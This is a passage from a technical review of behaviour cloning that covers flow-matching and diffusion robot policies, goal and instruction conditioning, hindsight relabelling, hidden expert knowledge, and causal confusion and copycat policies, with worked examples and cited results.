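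Representing actions as *tokens* turns the problem back into classification. OpenVLA, a robot model built on a language model, divides each dimension of the action into bins and predicts one bin after another, each as a token. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) gives its loss as the log loss averaged over these tokens. Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account, so the model can learn, for example, that a leftward reach goes with a particular wrist angle. It can represent a distribution with two peaks as easily as one with a single peak, but wide bins lose fine detail in the movement. A later section covers the theory of rounding actions in this way.

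An *energy-based* policy gives every possible action a score E, and lower scores mean higher probability:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) \;=\; \frac{e^{-E_\theta(h,a)}}{Z_\theta(h)}.$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over all possible actions, which is infeasible when an action has many dimensions. Training therefore estimates Z from a sample of wrong actions, and inaccurate estimates make training unstable. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided Z by learning the direction in which log-probability rises fastest as the action changes, which does not depend on Z because Z is the same for every action.

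In a diffusion policy, training adds a random amount of noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts. The loss is a squared error on the noise, but minimising it also minimises a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the method still approximates maximum likelihood.

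### One training step of flow matching

*Flow matching* is closely related to diffusion and is now common in large robot models. π0, the robot model mentioned earlier, uses it as its specialised loss. A network learns a velocity for every point between noise and action, and following these velocities carries a random starting point to a plausible action. One training step at the fork goes as follows.

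1. Take a recorded action, say a = −1 from a driver who went left, with its history h.
2. Draw noise z from a standard Gaussian, say 0.5, and a time t between 0 and 1, say 0.25.
3. Blend the two: x = ta + (1 − t)z = 0.125.
4. Compute the target velocity, a − z = −1.5, which would carry the noise to the action in a straight line.
5. Give the network x, t and h. If it predicts −0.4, the squared error is (−0.4 + 1.5)² = 1.21.
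6. Adjust θ slightly to reduce this error, and repeat with other actions, noise and times.

Although the loss is again a squared error, the result avoids the divider because the blend contains more of the action as t grows. At t = 0.25, the blend 0.125 could also have come from a driver who went right, with noise of −0.17 and a target velocity of 1.17. Given the point and the time, the probability is 57% for left and 43% for right, so the best prediction is the weighted average of the two velocities, −0.36. The network therefore does average the branches early on. At t = 0.75, the same blend comes from a right-turning driver with probability 93%, and the best velocity points firmly to the right. With a perfect network, every path ends at −1 or +1. Paths on a line cannot cross, so the lowest 60% of starting values, those below about 0.25, all go left.

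To act, the policy draws z and follows the velocities in a few steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a robot model with 552 billion parameters, takes four steps, and its large vision-and-language network needs to run only once per sequence of actions.

The example also shows why a flow can be hard to learn. Starting values just below and just above 0.25 must map to opposite actions. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes. Unless the map changes very sharply at the boundary, some draws will land between the modes, which here means on the divider.

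### Diffusion Policy and the challenge to it

Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on 15 tasks from four benchmarks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In a real-robot version of Push-T, where an arm has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% for the best mixture-based policy and none for the best energy-based one.

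The paper "Diffusion Policy" presents the ability to represent several modes as a key advantage of its method. From one position in simulated Push-T, where the robot could go around the block on either side, the policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. The mixture-based and energy-based policies favoured one side, and Behavior Transformers failed to commit to either. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the action distribution, because the methods also used different networks and, in simulation, Diffusion Policy commanded positions while the other methods commanded velocities.

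Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trained the same networks with flow matching and with squared error. Across 28 benchmarks, flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. When they fine-tuned π0 on the LIBERO benchmark, flow matching scored 81.6% on the hardest of four groups of tasks, compared with 78.0% for squared error. Squared error was slightly ahead in another group.

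Pan and colleagues replaced each action sampled from a flow policy with the average of 64 samples. If the policy's remaining advantage came from representing several modes, this averaging should cause failure, as it does at the fork. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. Even in deliberately ambiguous situations, the policy's samples formed a single cluster.

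Pan and colleagues also collected new demonstrations from a flow policy with its randomness switched off, so that the expert always acted the same way in the same situation. Flow still did better than squared error, by 72% to 64%, but the gap was less than half that with the original human demonstrations, where flow led by 78% to 58%. Variation in human behaviour may therefore account for part of flow's advantage where it has one, and they allow for some hidden multimodality.

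Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also found no significant multimodality in the diffusion policies they trained. Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in standard simulated benchmarks, and policies that output a single action remained competitive there too.

One reason is that recordings seldom contain the same observation twice. If one driver reached the fork in slightly brighter light than another, a network can fit both without any randomness by steering left in bright light and right in dim light. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in an artificial task with four valid modes and 1,000 training examples. A policy trained on one action for each of 1,000 observations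 memorised one mode per observation, whereas a policy trained on 100 actions for each of 10 observations spread its probability evenly over all four modes at those observations. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was also enough to learn the modes.

Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good, and put a mirror image of every demonstration into each training batch. All ten policies they trained still collapsed to one direction, which varied between policies and accounted for an average of 97.6% of each policy's runs.

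Zhang and colleagues calculated a denoiser directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, and it produced both directions about equally often. So diffusion can represent the two modes, and the failure came from training. Robot actions have few dimensions, and the two modes overlap heavily once noise is added. The network has to learn exactly when to stop averaging the modes and start separating them. If it separates them too weakly, a small accidental bias sends nearly every sample the same way. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues pair each action in a batch with nearby noise rather than random noise, so that each mode gets its own region of starting points. On three simulated tasks with two modes, this multiplied the share of the rarer mode by 6.0 to 14.6.

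Some policies do not collapse. *MOSS* (2026) reports flow policies in which different regions of the starting noise lead to different modes, although the regions intermix where they meet. In driving, *Diffusion-2BC* found that a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions but behaved inconsistently in city traffic without a route to follow.

Lei and colleagues still treat multimodality as a central difficulty. Their policy first picks a coarse mode and then fills in the detail. It averaged 72% success on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 51% for the best diffusion and flow baselines. The policy always picks the most probable mode, so its advantage cannot come from reproducing how often the expert chose each mode. The more likely reason is that it commits to a single mode, although the networks also differed.

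### What explains the success

Pan and colleagues attribute most of the apparent advantage of diffusion and flow to the modern networks and action chunks that came with them. A real gap remains on high-precision tasks, and they looked for the smallest change to plain squared error that would close it. They arrived at a policy that runs its network twice. In the first pass, the network predicts an action from the observation alone. In the second, it also receives an action as input. During training, this input is a blend of 90% expert action and 10% noise, and the network learns to predict the expert's action. When the robot runs, the input is the network's first prediction, scaled by 0.9 and without noise.

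This policy acts deterministically and does not learn a distribution, but it roughly matched flow across the benchmarks. Both the noise and the second pass were necessary. Noise without a second pass did no better than plain squared error, and a second pass without noise did worse. The likely reason is a small version of distribution shift inside the network. Without noise, the second pass is trained only on perfect first guesses but has to correct imperfect ones when the robot runs.

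At the fork, the first pass would still produce −0.2. An ideal second pass would then move the action to −1, because a blend of −0.18 is far more likely to have come from a left turn than from a right one. Such a blend would be extremely rare in training, whichever turn it came from, so a real network might not have learned this correction.

The two-pass policy, flow and plain squared error all had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so a closer fit to the expert does not explain the difference. Pan and colleagues also nudged the robot slightly off the expert's path and measured how much of each predicted action could not be expressed as a combination of expert actions in nearby states. This part was smaller for flow and the two-pass policy than for plain squared error. They suspect that precise tasks tolerate errors in some directions much better than in others, but they know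 of no mechanism that would make this part smaller for these two methods.

Developers have not settled on one kind of output. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares four representative designs for robot models, of which two use flow matching, one uses tokens and one predicts a single continuous action. *A1* (2026), an open-source robot model, has two versions, one trained with flow matching and one with absolute error.

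Keeping several modes also has benefits beyond success in a single run. If an obstacle blocks its preferred route, a policy that has lost the other route may fail even though the demonstrations contained it. Methods that sample many actions and keep the best, or that improve a clone by reinforcement learning, also depend on some variety in the clone's actions. Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot unloading boxes from a truck. At random moments, they queried the demonstrator several times from exactly the same state. In one example, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of four possible grasps, while ten from a policy trained on ordinary data all chose the same one. Picking the best of several samples and further training on the policy's own improved actions both worked substantially better with the new data. This way of collecting data suits simulators and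 planning programs, which can return to the same state as often as necessary, but a person driving a real car cannot repeat a state exactly.

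## Conditioning on a goal

Much of the difficulty at the fork in the last section came from not knowing where each driver was heading. A *goal-conditioned* policy π(a | h, g) takes the goal g as an extra input. The goal may be a target state (such as a block's final position), an image of the finished job, a route command, or a sentence. In *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, for example, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the policy both recent observations and the observations it should bring about.

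Suppose two destinations are equally common and the policy's input doesn't indicate which one applies. If the policy has no memory and redraws its choice at each of five steps, the chance that all five draws agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. The rest of the time it changes course at least once. A policy that also receives its past actions as input could stick to its first choice, but that choice would still be random. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a car driven by a policy like this would wander the streets, and its passenger couldn't direct it.

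Knowing the goal also lowers the best achievable loss. If two turns are equally common, the minimum is ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) without the goal, and zero with it if the goal determines the turn. In general, the minimum falls by the *conditional mutual information* I(A; G | H), which is the information the goal provides about the expert's action beyond what the history provides. If the history always determines the goal, this quantity is zero, and a policy that ignores g can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

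### Goals and skill in the flying clones

Bain and Sammut blamed the brittleness of the early flying clones on their lack of goals. A clone that did not represent what an action was meant to achieve could not find another action to achieve it in an unfamiliar situation.

Their alternative, GRAIL, learned two kinds of rules from a pilot's logs. Goal rules gave the values the pilot was aiming for. One set of goal rules for take-off set the target pitch at about 10 degrees nose-up until the aircraft reached roughly 1,920 feet, then at 4 degrees and finally at 2. Effects rules described what the controls do, for instance that an elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose by 0.3 degrees per second. The program subtracted the present angle from the target angle and chose the elevator setting whose effect came closest to the difference.

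GRAIL's take-off rules took up 65 lines of code, compared with 221 for the older method, and came from one recorded flight instead of 30. Its rules for the landing approach took up 680 lines, compared with 8,542. However, GRAIL still did not land as well as the older clones, and Bain and Sammut had not yet tested their expectation that it would cope better with changed starting conditions.

Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, also learned the goal settings, separately from the control skill. Their clones flew manoeuvres in turbulence and could reuse them on a flight path that included new manoeuvres, as the separation was meant to allow.

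*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* describes a related design, which learns a typical trajectory and a model f of how the aircraft responds. At each step, it takes the next point s* on the trajectory as a sub-goal and chooses

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; d\big(f(s,a'),\, s^*\big),$$

where s is the present state and d measures the difference between two states. This controller copies where the expert was going but works out its own actions, so it is no longer behaviour cloning in the strict sense. The methods in the rest of this section keep a single policy trained on the expert's actions and supply the goal as an input.

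### Route commands

Codevilla and colleagues used four commands: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. During two hours of recorded driving in a simulated town, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel to indicate each choice. In the tests, a route planner issued the commands.

They compared two ways of using a command. One network received it as an extra input alongside the image and speed. The other had a separate output branch for each command, which acted as a switch between the branches. Codevilla and colleagues built the second because nothing forces a network to take an extra input into account. Each policy attempted 50 trips of at least a kilometre in the training town and 50 in a new one, with these success rates:

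| What the policy received | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 20% | 26% |
| An arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| A command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| A command that selects a branch | 88% | 64% |

The policy with the arrow had accurate information about its destination at every step, yet it did little better than the policy with none. It tended to leave the road to try a shortcut. Converting a direction into a series of turns requires route planning, which this network did not learn. With commands, the planner chose the turns, so the high success rates depended on both the planner and the cloned policy.

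On a one-fifth-scale truck driven through 14 real intersections, the branched policy missed no turns, while the one with the extra input missed 11%.

### Hindsight relabelling

Commands and target images take effort to record, but a recording already contains many goals, because earlier actions led to each state in it. *Hindsight relabelling* uses a later state as the goal for the actions that led to it. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, applied it to "play", in which people operated a simulated robot arm however they liked, at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons.

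1. Record observations and actions continuously, without dividing them into tasks.
2. Cut out a random window, say 32 steps or about a second, in which the arm happens to pull the drawer open.
3. Take the last observation in the window, with the drawer open, as the goal.
4. Pair every earlier observation in the window, and this goal, with the action the person took.
5. Train on these examples with log loss, then repeat with other windows.

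For a window of κ steps that starts at step k, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t=k}^{k+\kappa-1}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{k+\kappa}).$$

Training does not require a label identifying this as a drawer task. To use the policy, a person supplies the observation they want the robot to bring about.

There can be several ways to reach the same goal, such as placing, tossing or bouncing a ball into a cup. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a latent "plan", a random input of the kind described in the last section, which the policy redraws about once a second. A single such policy, trained on about seven hours of play, succeeded in 85.5% of attempts at 18 tasks. Eighteen separate clones, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The single policy had more data, since the demonstrations totalled only about 90 minutes, but when trained on just 30 minutes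 of play it still reached 71.8%. These policies received the exact positions of the objects rather than camera images.

In the same recording time, play covered 4.2 times as much of the range of possible situations as demonstrations, which probably explains much of the result. The play-trained policies were also more robust to changes in starting position, and some retried after failing.

Other experiments confirm that conditioning on a goal is not enough if the policy cannot represent several ways of reaching it. Lee and colleagues gave policies four goals in sequence in a simulated kitchen. Plain goal-conditioned cloning achieved 0.15 goals on average, while policies with richer action distributions achieved between 3.09 and 3.78. The policies also differed in other parts of their design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the action distribution.

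Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trained a policy without human demonstrations. The policy starts with random actions and usually misses its goal. They relabel each attempt as a demonstration of how to reach the states it did reach, retrain on all attempts so far, and repeat. Each pair of an earlier and a later state gives a training example, so a run of 50 steps yields 1,225. On five simulated control tasks, this method generally matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, though one of them was slightly better at opening a door. Learning was much slower when they collected all the data with a fixed policy instead of the latest one. Ghosh and colleagues class the method as reinforcement learning, although each round of training is ordinary cloning.

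They also proved a guarantee for deterministic environments. If the data-collecting policy gives every action nonzero probability, and the learned policy is everywhere within ε of the ideal solution to the cloning problem (in total variation distance), the learned policy's chance of reaching the goal in T steps is less than εT below the best possible. The guarantee is loose, since an ε of 0.01 over 50 steps allows a loss of nearly 50 percentage points.

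### When the outcome was luck

In an environment with randomness, a trajectory may reach a goal despite a bad action. Paster, McIlraith and Ba give an example in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), where the goal is a reward of 1 and the recorded policy chose each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half of the time, but its losses are large enough to make its average reward −2.5. The other gamble never gives exactly 1.

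Among the runs that earned a reward of 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the first gamble. A clone of those runs will gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data will not help, because the clone already fits the successful runs perfectly and its training set leaves out the runs in which the same gamble lost.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. If π_old produced the data, cloning the runs that reached g gives

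$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \;=\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The new policy takes each action as often as the old one did, multiplied by how much that action raised the chance of reaching the goal. It does not simply pick the action most likely to reach the goal. Both rules choose the same action if one action always reaches the goal and the others never do, so the problem disappears in many deterministic tasks.

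Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reach a goal reliably only if reaching it is statistically independent of the environment's random events. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that are independent of those events, labels each run with its group's average reward, and trains on those labels. It therefore needs recorded rewards, which ordinary cloning does not. On the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, while conditioning on each run's own reward scored −0.02. At Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and the other method 0.80.

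Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact cloning of a policy's successful runs cannot lower its success rate. When it fails, the policy barely changes. For example, if a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, cloning its successes raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible improvement.

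In the gambling example, the chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.83, as Russo's theorem requires. The average reward is still negative because "earned 1" was a poor measure of success, a danger Russo warns about when people turn a reward into a pass/fail test.

Repeating the procedure also helps. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, repetition converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy already takes. In the gambling example, the share of bad gambles falls from 33% to 20% after the second round and to 3% after the fifth. But with success rates as close as 0.495 and 0.505, the better action needs 230 rounds to reach a share of 99%. Every round also requires new rollouts and a judgement of which ones succeeded, so the procedure can't be repeated with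 only a fixed set of recordings.

Relabelling also causes a problem when there are several goals, because it discards the goal the policy was pursuing in each run. Suppose action A reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.4, and action B does the reverse. A policy that always picks the better action for its goal succeeds 60% of the time. If the two goals are equally common, recordings of this policy contain A and B equally often. After relabelling, the clone picks A for goal 1 with probability 0.6, and its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

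Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analyse relabelling this way, as averaging the policies for different goals and then reweighting the actions. In their example, performance also fell by 13%, and they show that repetition can make it worse. Russo's guarantee still holds, but it compares the clone with the averaged policy, which in my example succeeds only half the time.

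Eysenbach and colleagues propose a modified method that guarantees improvement under certain assumptions. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) instead adds negative feedback, so a run that missed its original goal also counts as evidence against taking those actions for that goal.

### Instructions to robots

Most people would rather tell a robot what to do than show it an image of the result. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) trained one policy on both kinds of goal, using relabelled play in which a small fraction of the windows were also paired with written instructions. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) collected far more instructions, recording 610,608 episodes in which one person set a task in a virtual playroom and another carried it out.

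Even a person may have to guess what an instruction means. In one episode, one person looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked another to lift the object next to the magenta table. The second person found a blue keyboard there and lifted that instead.

Being told a goal, inferring it and adopting it are different things. A policy is told a goal when g is one of its inputs. It infers a goal when it uses the scene or the history to predict what the demonstrator would have been trying to do. Adopting a goal means here only that the policy acts differently when the goal is different, and finds another way to the same goal after a disturbance. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) makes part of this distinction explicit by separating the command a driver issues from the command the vehicle should execute.

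Success on a familiar task does not show which of these has happened. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four current robot policies on simulated scenes that each contained six objects. With the original instructions, the policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts. The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, one that the robot could see and reach and that also appeared in the training data. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two policies they tested went for the original object in 81% and 94% of trials.

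The policies were given one goal but acted on another, which they inferred from the scene. Jiang and colleagues could identify the newly named object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, so the networks had processed the words, but the name rarely determined which object the arm approached. Two of the four policies also learned to predict future images, but this did not prevent the failure.

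The log loss permits this behaviour. If each training scene always comes with the same task, the instruction adds no information about the action, and I(A; G | H) is zero. *APT* (2026) also reports that current policies struggle with unseen instructions and new combinations of familiar ones, and it points to a related imbalance. A recording of T steps contains T pairs of images and actions but only one instruction, so a network can learn to act from the images alone. To counter this, *APT* pretrains the part of the network that produces actions on more balanced data.

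Other papers test for the same shortcut in different ways. *LA4VLA* (2026) keeps a simple instruction such as "lower the object", removes the image or replaces it with a conflicting one, and checks whether the predicted movement still goes in the instructed direction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates what to do from how to do it, on the grounds that accurate advice on how to do a task should raise a policy's success rate, or at least not lower it.

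Instructions matter more when the scene leaves the task open. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences and counted how often the policies still completed the original task. Success fell to between 49% and 87% on the group of tasks described above, where the scene reveals the target, and to between 4% and 12% on another group, where the same scene can call for different tasks. Recording several tasks from each starting scene should therefore make policies depend more on instructions, just as recording different turns at the same junctions made them depend more on route commands.

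## Conditioning on history when observations are partial

Knowing the expert's goal does not make up for what the sensors miss. The motorway car needed several consecutive images to judge the speed of the car in front, but earlier observations can reveal missing information only if that information affected them.

Some experts use a very long history. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, cloned AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the dungeon game NetHack and keeps extensive track of what has happened. The clone's loss on held-out games fell considerably as they lengthened its context to 4,096, and very little after that. The loss also fell when they showed the clone the player's inventory, which AutoAscend uses but earlier clones had usually not received. Both tests measured only the loss. When Tuyls and colleagues varied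 the size of the model and the dataset, a lower loss went with a higher game score, but other experiments show that adding history can lower the loss without improving performance.

### When the expert knew more

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a task with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. If the prize is equally often in each box, a clone learns to open each box half the time. It therefore gets the frog in half its attempts, and more recordings or a larger network would not help.

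In general, let c be a hidden fact that the expert knows. The policy with the lowest expected log loss is then

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) \;=\; \sum_{c} P(c \mid h_t)\;\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t, c),$$

where P(c | h_t) is the probability of c given the history in the expert's runs. The clone imitates an average of what the expert would do in each case, weighted by how likely each case is.

Over a longer task, the clone may observe enough to infer c. But it was trained on the expert's runs, where earlier actions are good evidence about c because the expert knew c when choosing them. In a rollout, the earlier actions are the clone's own guesses, but the policy still treats them as if an informed expert had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. In the box task, a model trained on the recordings opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because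 it always was when the expert opened that box.

They also give a version with more steps, in which a gambling machine has five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best, but is imperfect and pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the clone first pulls lever 3, at random, and wins nothing. The expert's data imply these weights:

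- If lever 3 is the best, the chance of this pull and this result is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.
- If one of the other levers is the best, the chance is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and there are four such cases.

The probability that lever 3 is the best rises from 20% before the pull to 0.15/0.45, or 33%, so losing has made the clone more likely to pull lever 3 again. The correct calculation leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, because a random pull carries no information about which lever is best, and gives 0.25/3.25, or about 8%. In the clone's calculation, each further loss on lever 3 doubles its odds against any other lever, when it should cut them to a third.

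The correct calculation treats the clone's action as an *intervention*, the term in causal inference for a value set from outside, written do(a). Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each calculation. When the policy treated its own pulls as the expert's, two of the three runs settled on a wrong lever. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs ended on the best lever. They trace a failure of goal conditioning to the same mistake. Choosing a desired outcome is also an action, so conditioning on it as if it had been observed leads to false conclusions about hidden facts, as with the lucky gambles in the previous section.

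### Latching, and what interaction changes

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar five-armed task with noisy feedback on whether each pull was correct. In some settings, the clone picked an arm at random and repeated it forever, which they call *latching*. It was therefore right in only one run in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Their learners calculated the probabilities exactly, so the failure can't be due to too little data or poor training.

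A slight change in the noise could decide whether cloning matched the expert or failed completely. Cloning also worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. The lever example suggests why. An expert who pulled the best lever only 25% of the time would pull each of the others 18.75% of the time. The clone's own pull would then multiply the odds by only 1.33, while a loss would still cut them to a third, so the loss would outweigh the pull.

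Interactive training avoids the problem because the expert, who knows c, labels the situations the learner reaches. In these data, only the results of the learner's earlier guesses are evidence about c, not the guesses themselves, so a policy trained on the data learns to rely on the results. DAgger is usually used to correct distribution shift. Ortega and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when the expert knows facts hidden from the learner, the expert's labels remain necessary however good the model is.

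Fixed recordings generally cannot replace these labels. If the learner opens box 2 but the recording continues from box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that run. Ortega and colleagues expect the harm to be small, however, when the hidden fact can be inferred from the observations.

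Swamy and colleagues consider tasks in which c stays the same throughout a run, the history eventually identifies it, and the learner can recover from early mistakes. They prove that an interactive learner's average shortfall over a long run then depends only on the error that remains once it has had time to identify c. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from the first step onwards, and in some tasks no better bound is possible.

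They also tested simulated robots. In one task, a running robot had to match a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner could see only whether its speed was above or below it. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. DAgger showed no such sharp decline. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that change during a run, and to influences that neither the learner nor the expert can see.

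### Repeating the last action

A cloned policy can get stuck even when its inputs contain everything it needs. Suppose a driver only brakes or accelerates, and repeats the previous action on 95% of steps. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 95% of the time on both training and held-out recordings. But once the car stops at a red light, the last action was to brake, so the policy keeps braking after the light turns green and the car never moves off.

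Compare this with a policy that looks at the road and gets 90% of steps right. It might drive much better, but it has the worse loss. If each policy gives its preferred action a probability equal to its accuracy, the copying policy has a loss of 0.20 nats and the other 0.33. (A copying policy that drew its actions from those probabilities would eventually move off, after 20 steps on average, whatever the colour of the light.)

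Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that training favours copying when the fraction of steps on which copying fails is smaller than the error of the best policy the learner could represent. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it implies that training favours copying more strongly as the expert's actions become more repetitive and as the rest of the task becomes harder to learn.

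Pomerleau guarded against the same kind of shortcut in ALVINN in 1988, though there the network could have copied a brightness reading rather than a steering action. The road's relative brightness rarely changed between images, so copying the previous reading would nearly always have given the right answer. Early in training, Pomerleau therefore randomised the feedback unit that carried this reading. Once the network could work out the brightness from the image, he supplied the true value, which helped it to steer.

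### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the driver's braking well, but the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road and the pedestrians, and drives better with less information.

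To test this, they trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations with the same network design. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action. In two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and the other policy got random noise in its place. In three Atari games, the previous action appeared as a symbol drawn on the screen, and the other policy saw the ordinary screen.

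All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough data, the policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's performance, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower held-out loss but scored worse when it played.

The added symbol was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others, which used a realistic video game. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did, with more than twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions.

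Their remedy looks for the inputs that really influence the expert:

1. Describe the situation by n separate variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. A mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, records one hypothesis about which are causes.
2. Train a single network on the demonstrations under randomly chosen masks. It receives the unmasked variables and the mask itself, so it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ hypotheses.
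3. Run the policy for one mask through a whole episode and record its total reward.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from the mask, and use it to choose promising masks to try next.
5. After enough episodes, keep the mask the model rates highest.

In a second version, an expert labels situations in which the masked policies disagree most, and these labels replace the rewards.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method correctly identified the causes and, within tens of episodes, performed nearly as well as the policies that had never seen the previous action. It also matched its comparison policy on two of the three Atari games and improved on the confused policy in the third. Expert labels worked on the control tasks with far fewer queries than DAgger needed, but they did not work on Atari.

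The remedy needs separate variables to mask. For Atari, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and when they deliberately mixed the variables together in MountainCar, the results got worse. The remedy also needs rewards or an expert, so it is no longer pure behaviour cloning. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, but they must be able to choose the state in which a run starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert, and they apply it to two illustrative control tasks.

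### Copycat policies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the *copycat problem*, a common form of causal confusion in which a clone learns to repeat the expert's previous action. The clone can often recover that action from two successive observations, so leaving past actions out of the input, as Kieto did, may not prevent copying.

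In one experiment, clones were trained on six simulated robots and shown the positions of the joints but not their speeds, though the experts had seen everything. A clone that received two successive observations could estimate the speeds, and it did better than a clone that received only one in five of the six tasks. It still performed well below the expert in most tasks. In all six, its actions were easier to predict from its nine previous actions than the expert's were. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some clones trained on a running robot never started to move.

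Their remedy trains three networks together. An encoder E turns the observation history into a code, F predicts the expert's action a_t from that code, and an adversary D tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1}. The encoder learns to help F and hinder D:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),\,a_t)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, K \;-\; \alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_t, a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big).$$

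Here ℓ is a prediction error such as squared error, μ_t is the code, and e_t is the code with noise added. K penalises information that passes through the noisy code, and λ and α set the strength of the two additions.

The adversary D also receives the current action a_t. Successive actions are similar, so removing everything about the previous action would remove much of the information F uses to predict the current one. Because D already has a_t, hiding information that the two actions share does not make D's predictions worse, so training pushes the encoder to remove only what is specific to the previous action.

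The table gives average total reward, where higher is better. The DAgger learner could ask the expert for 1,000 labels, or 500,000 on Humanoid.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | With adversary | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
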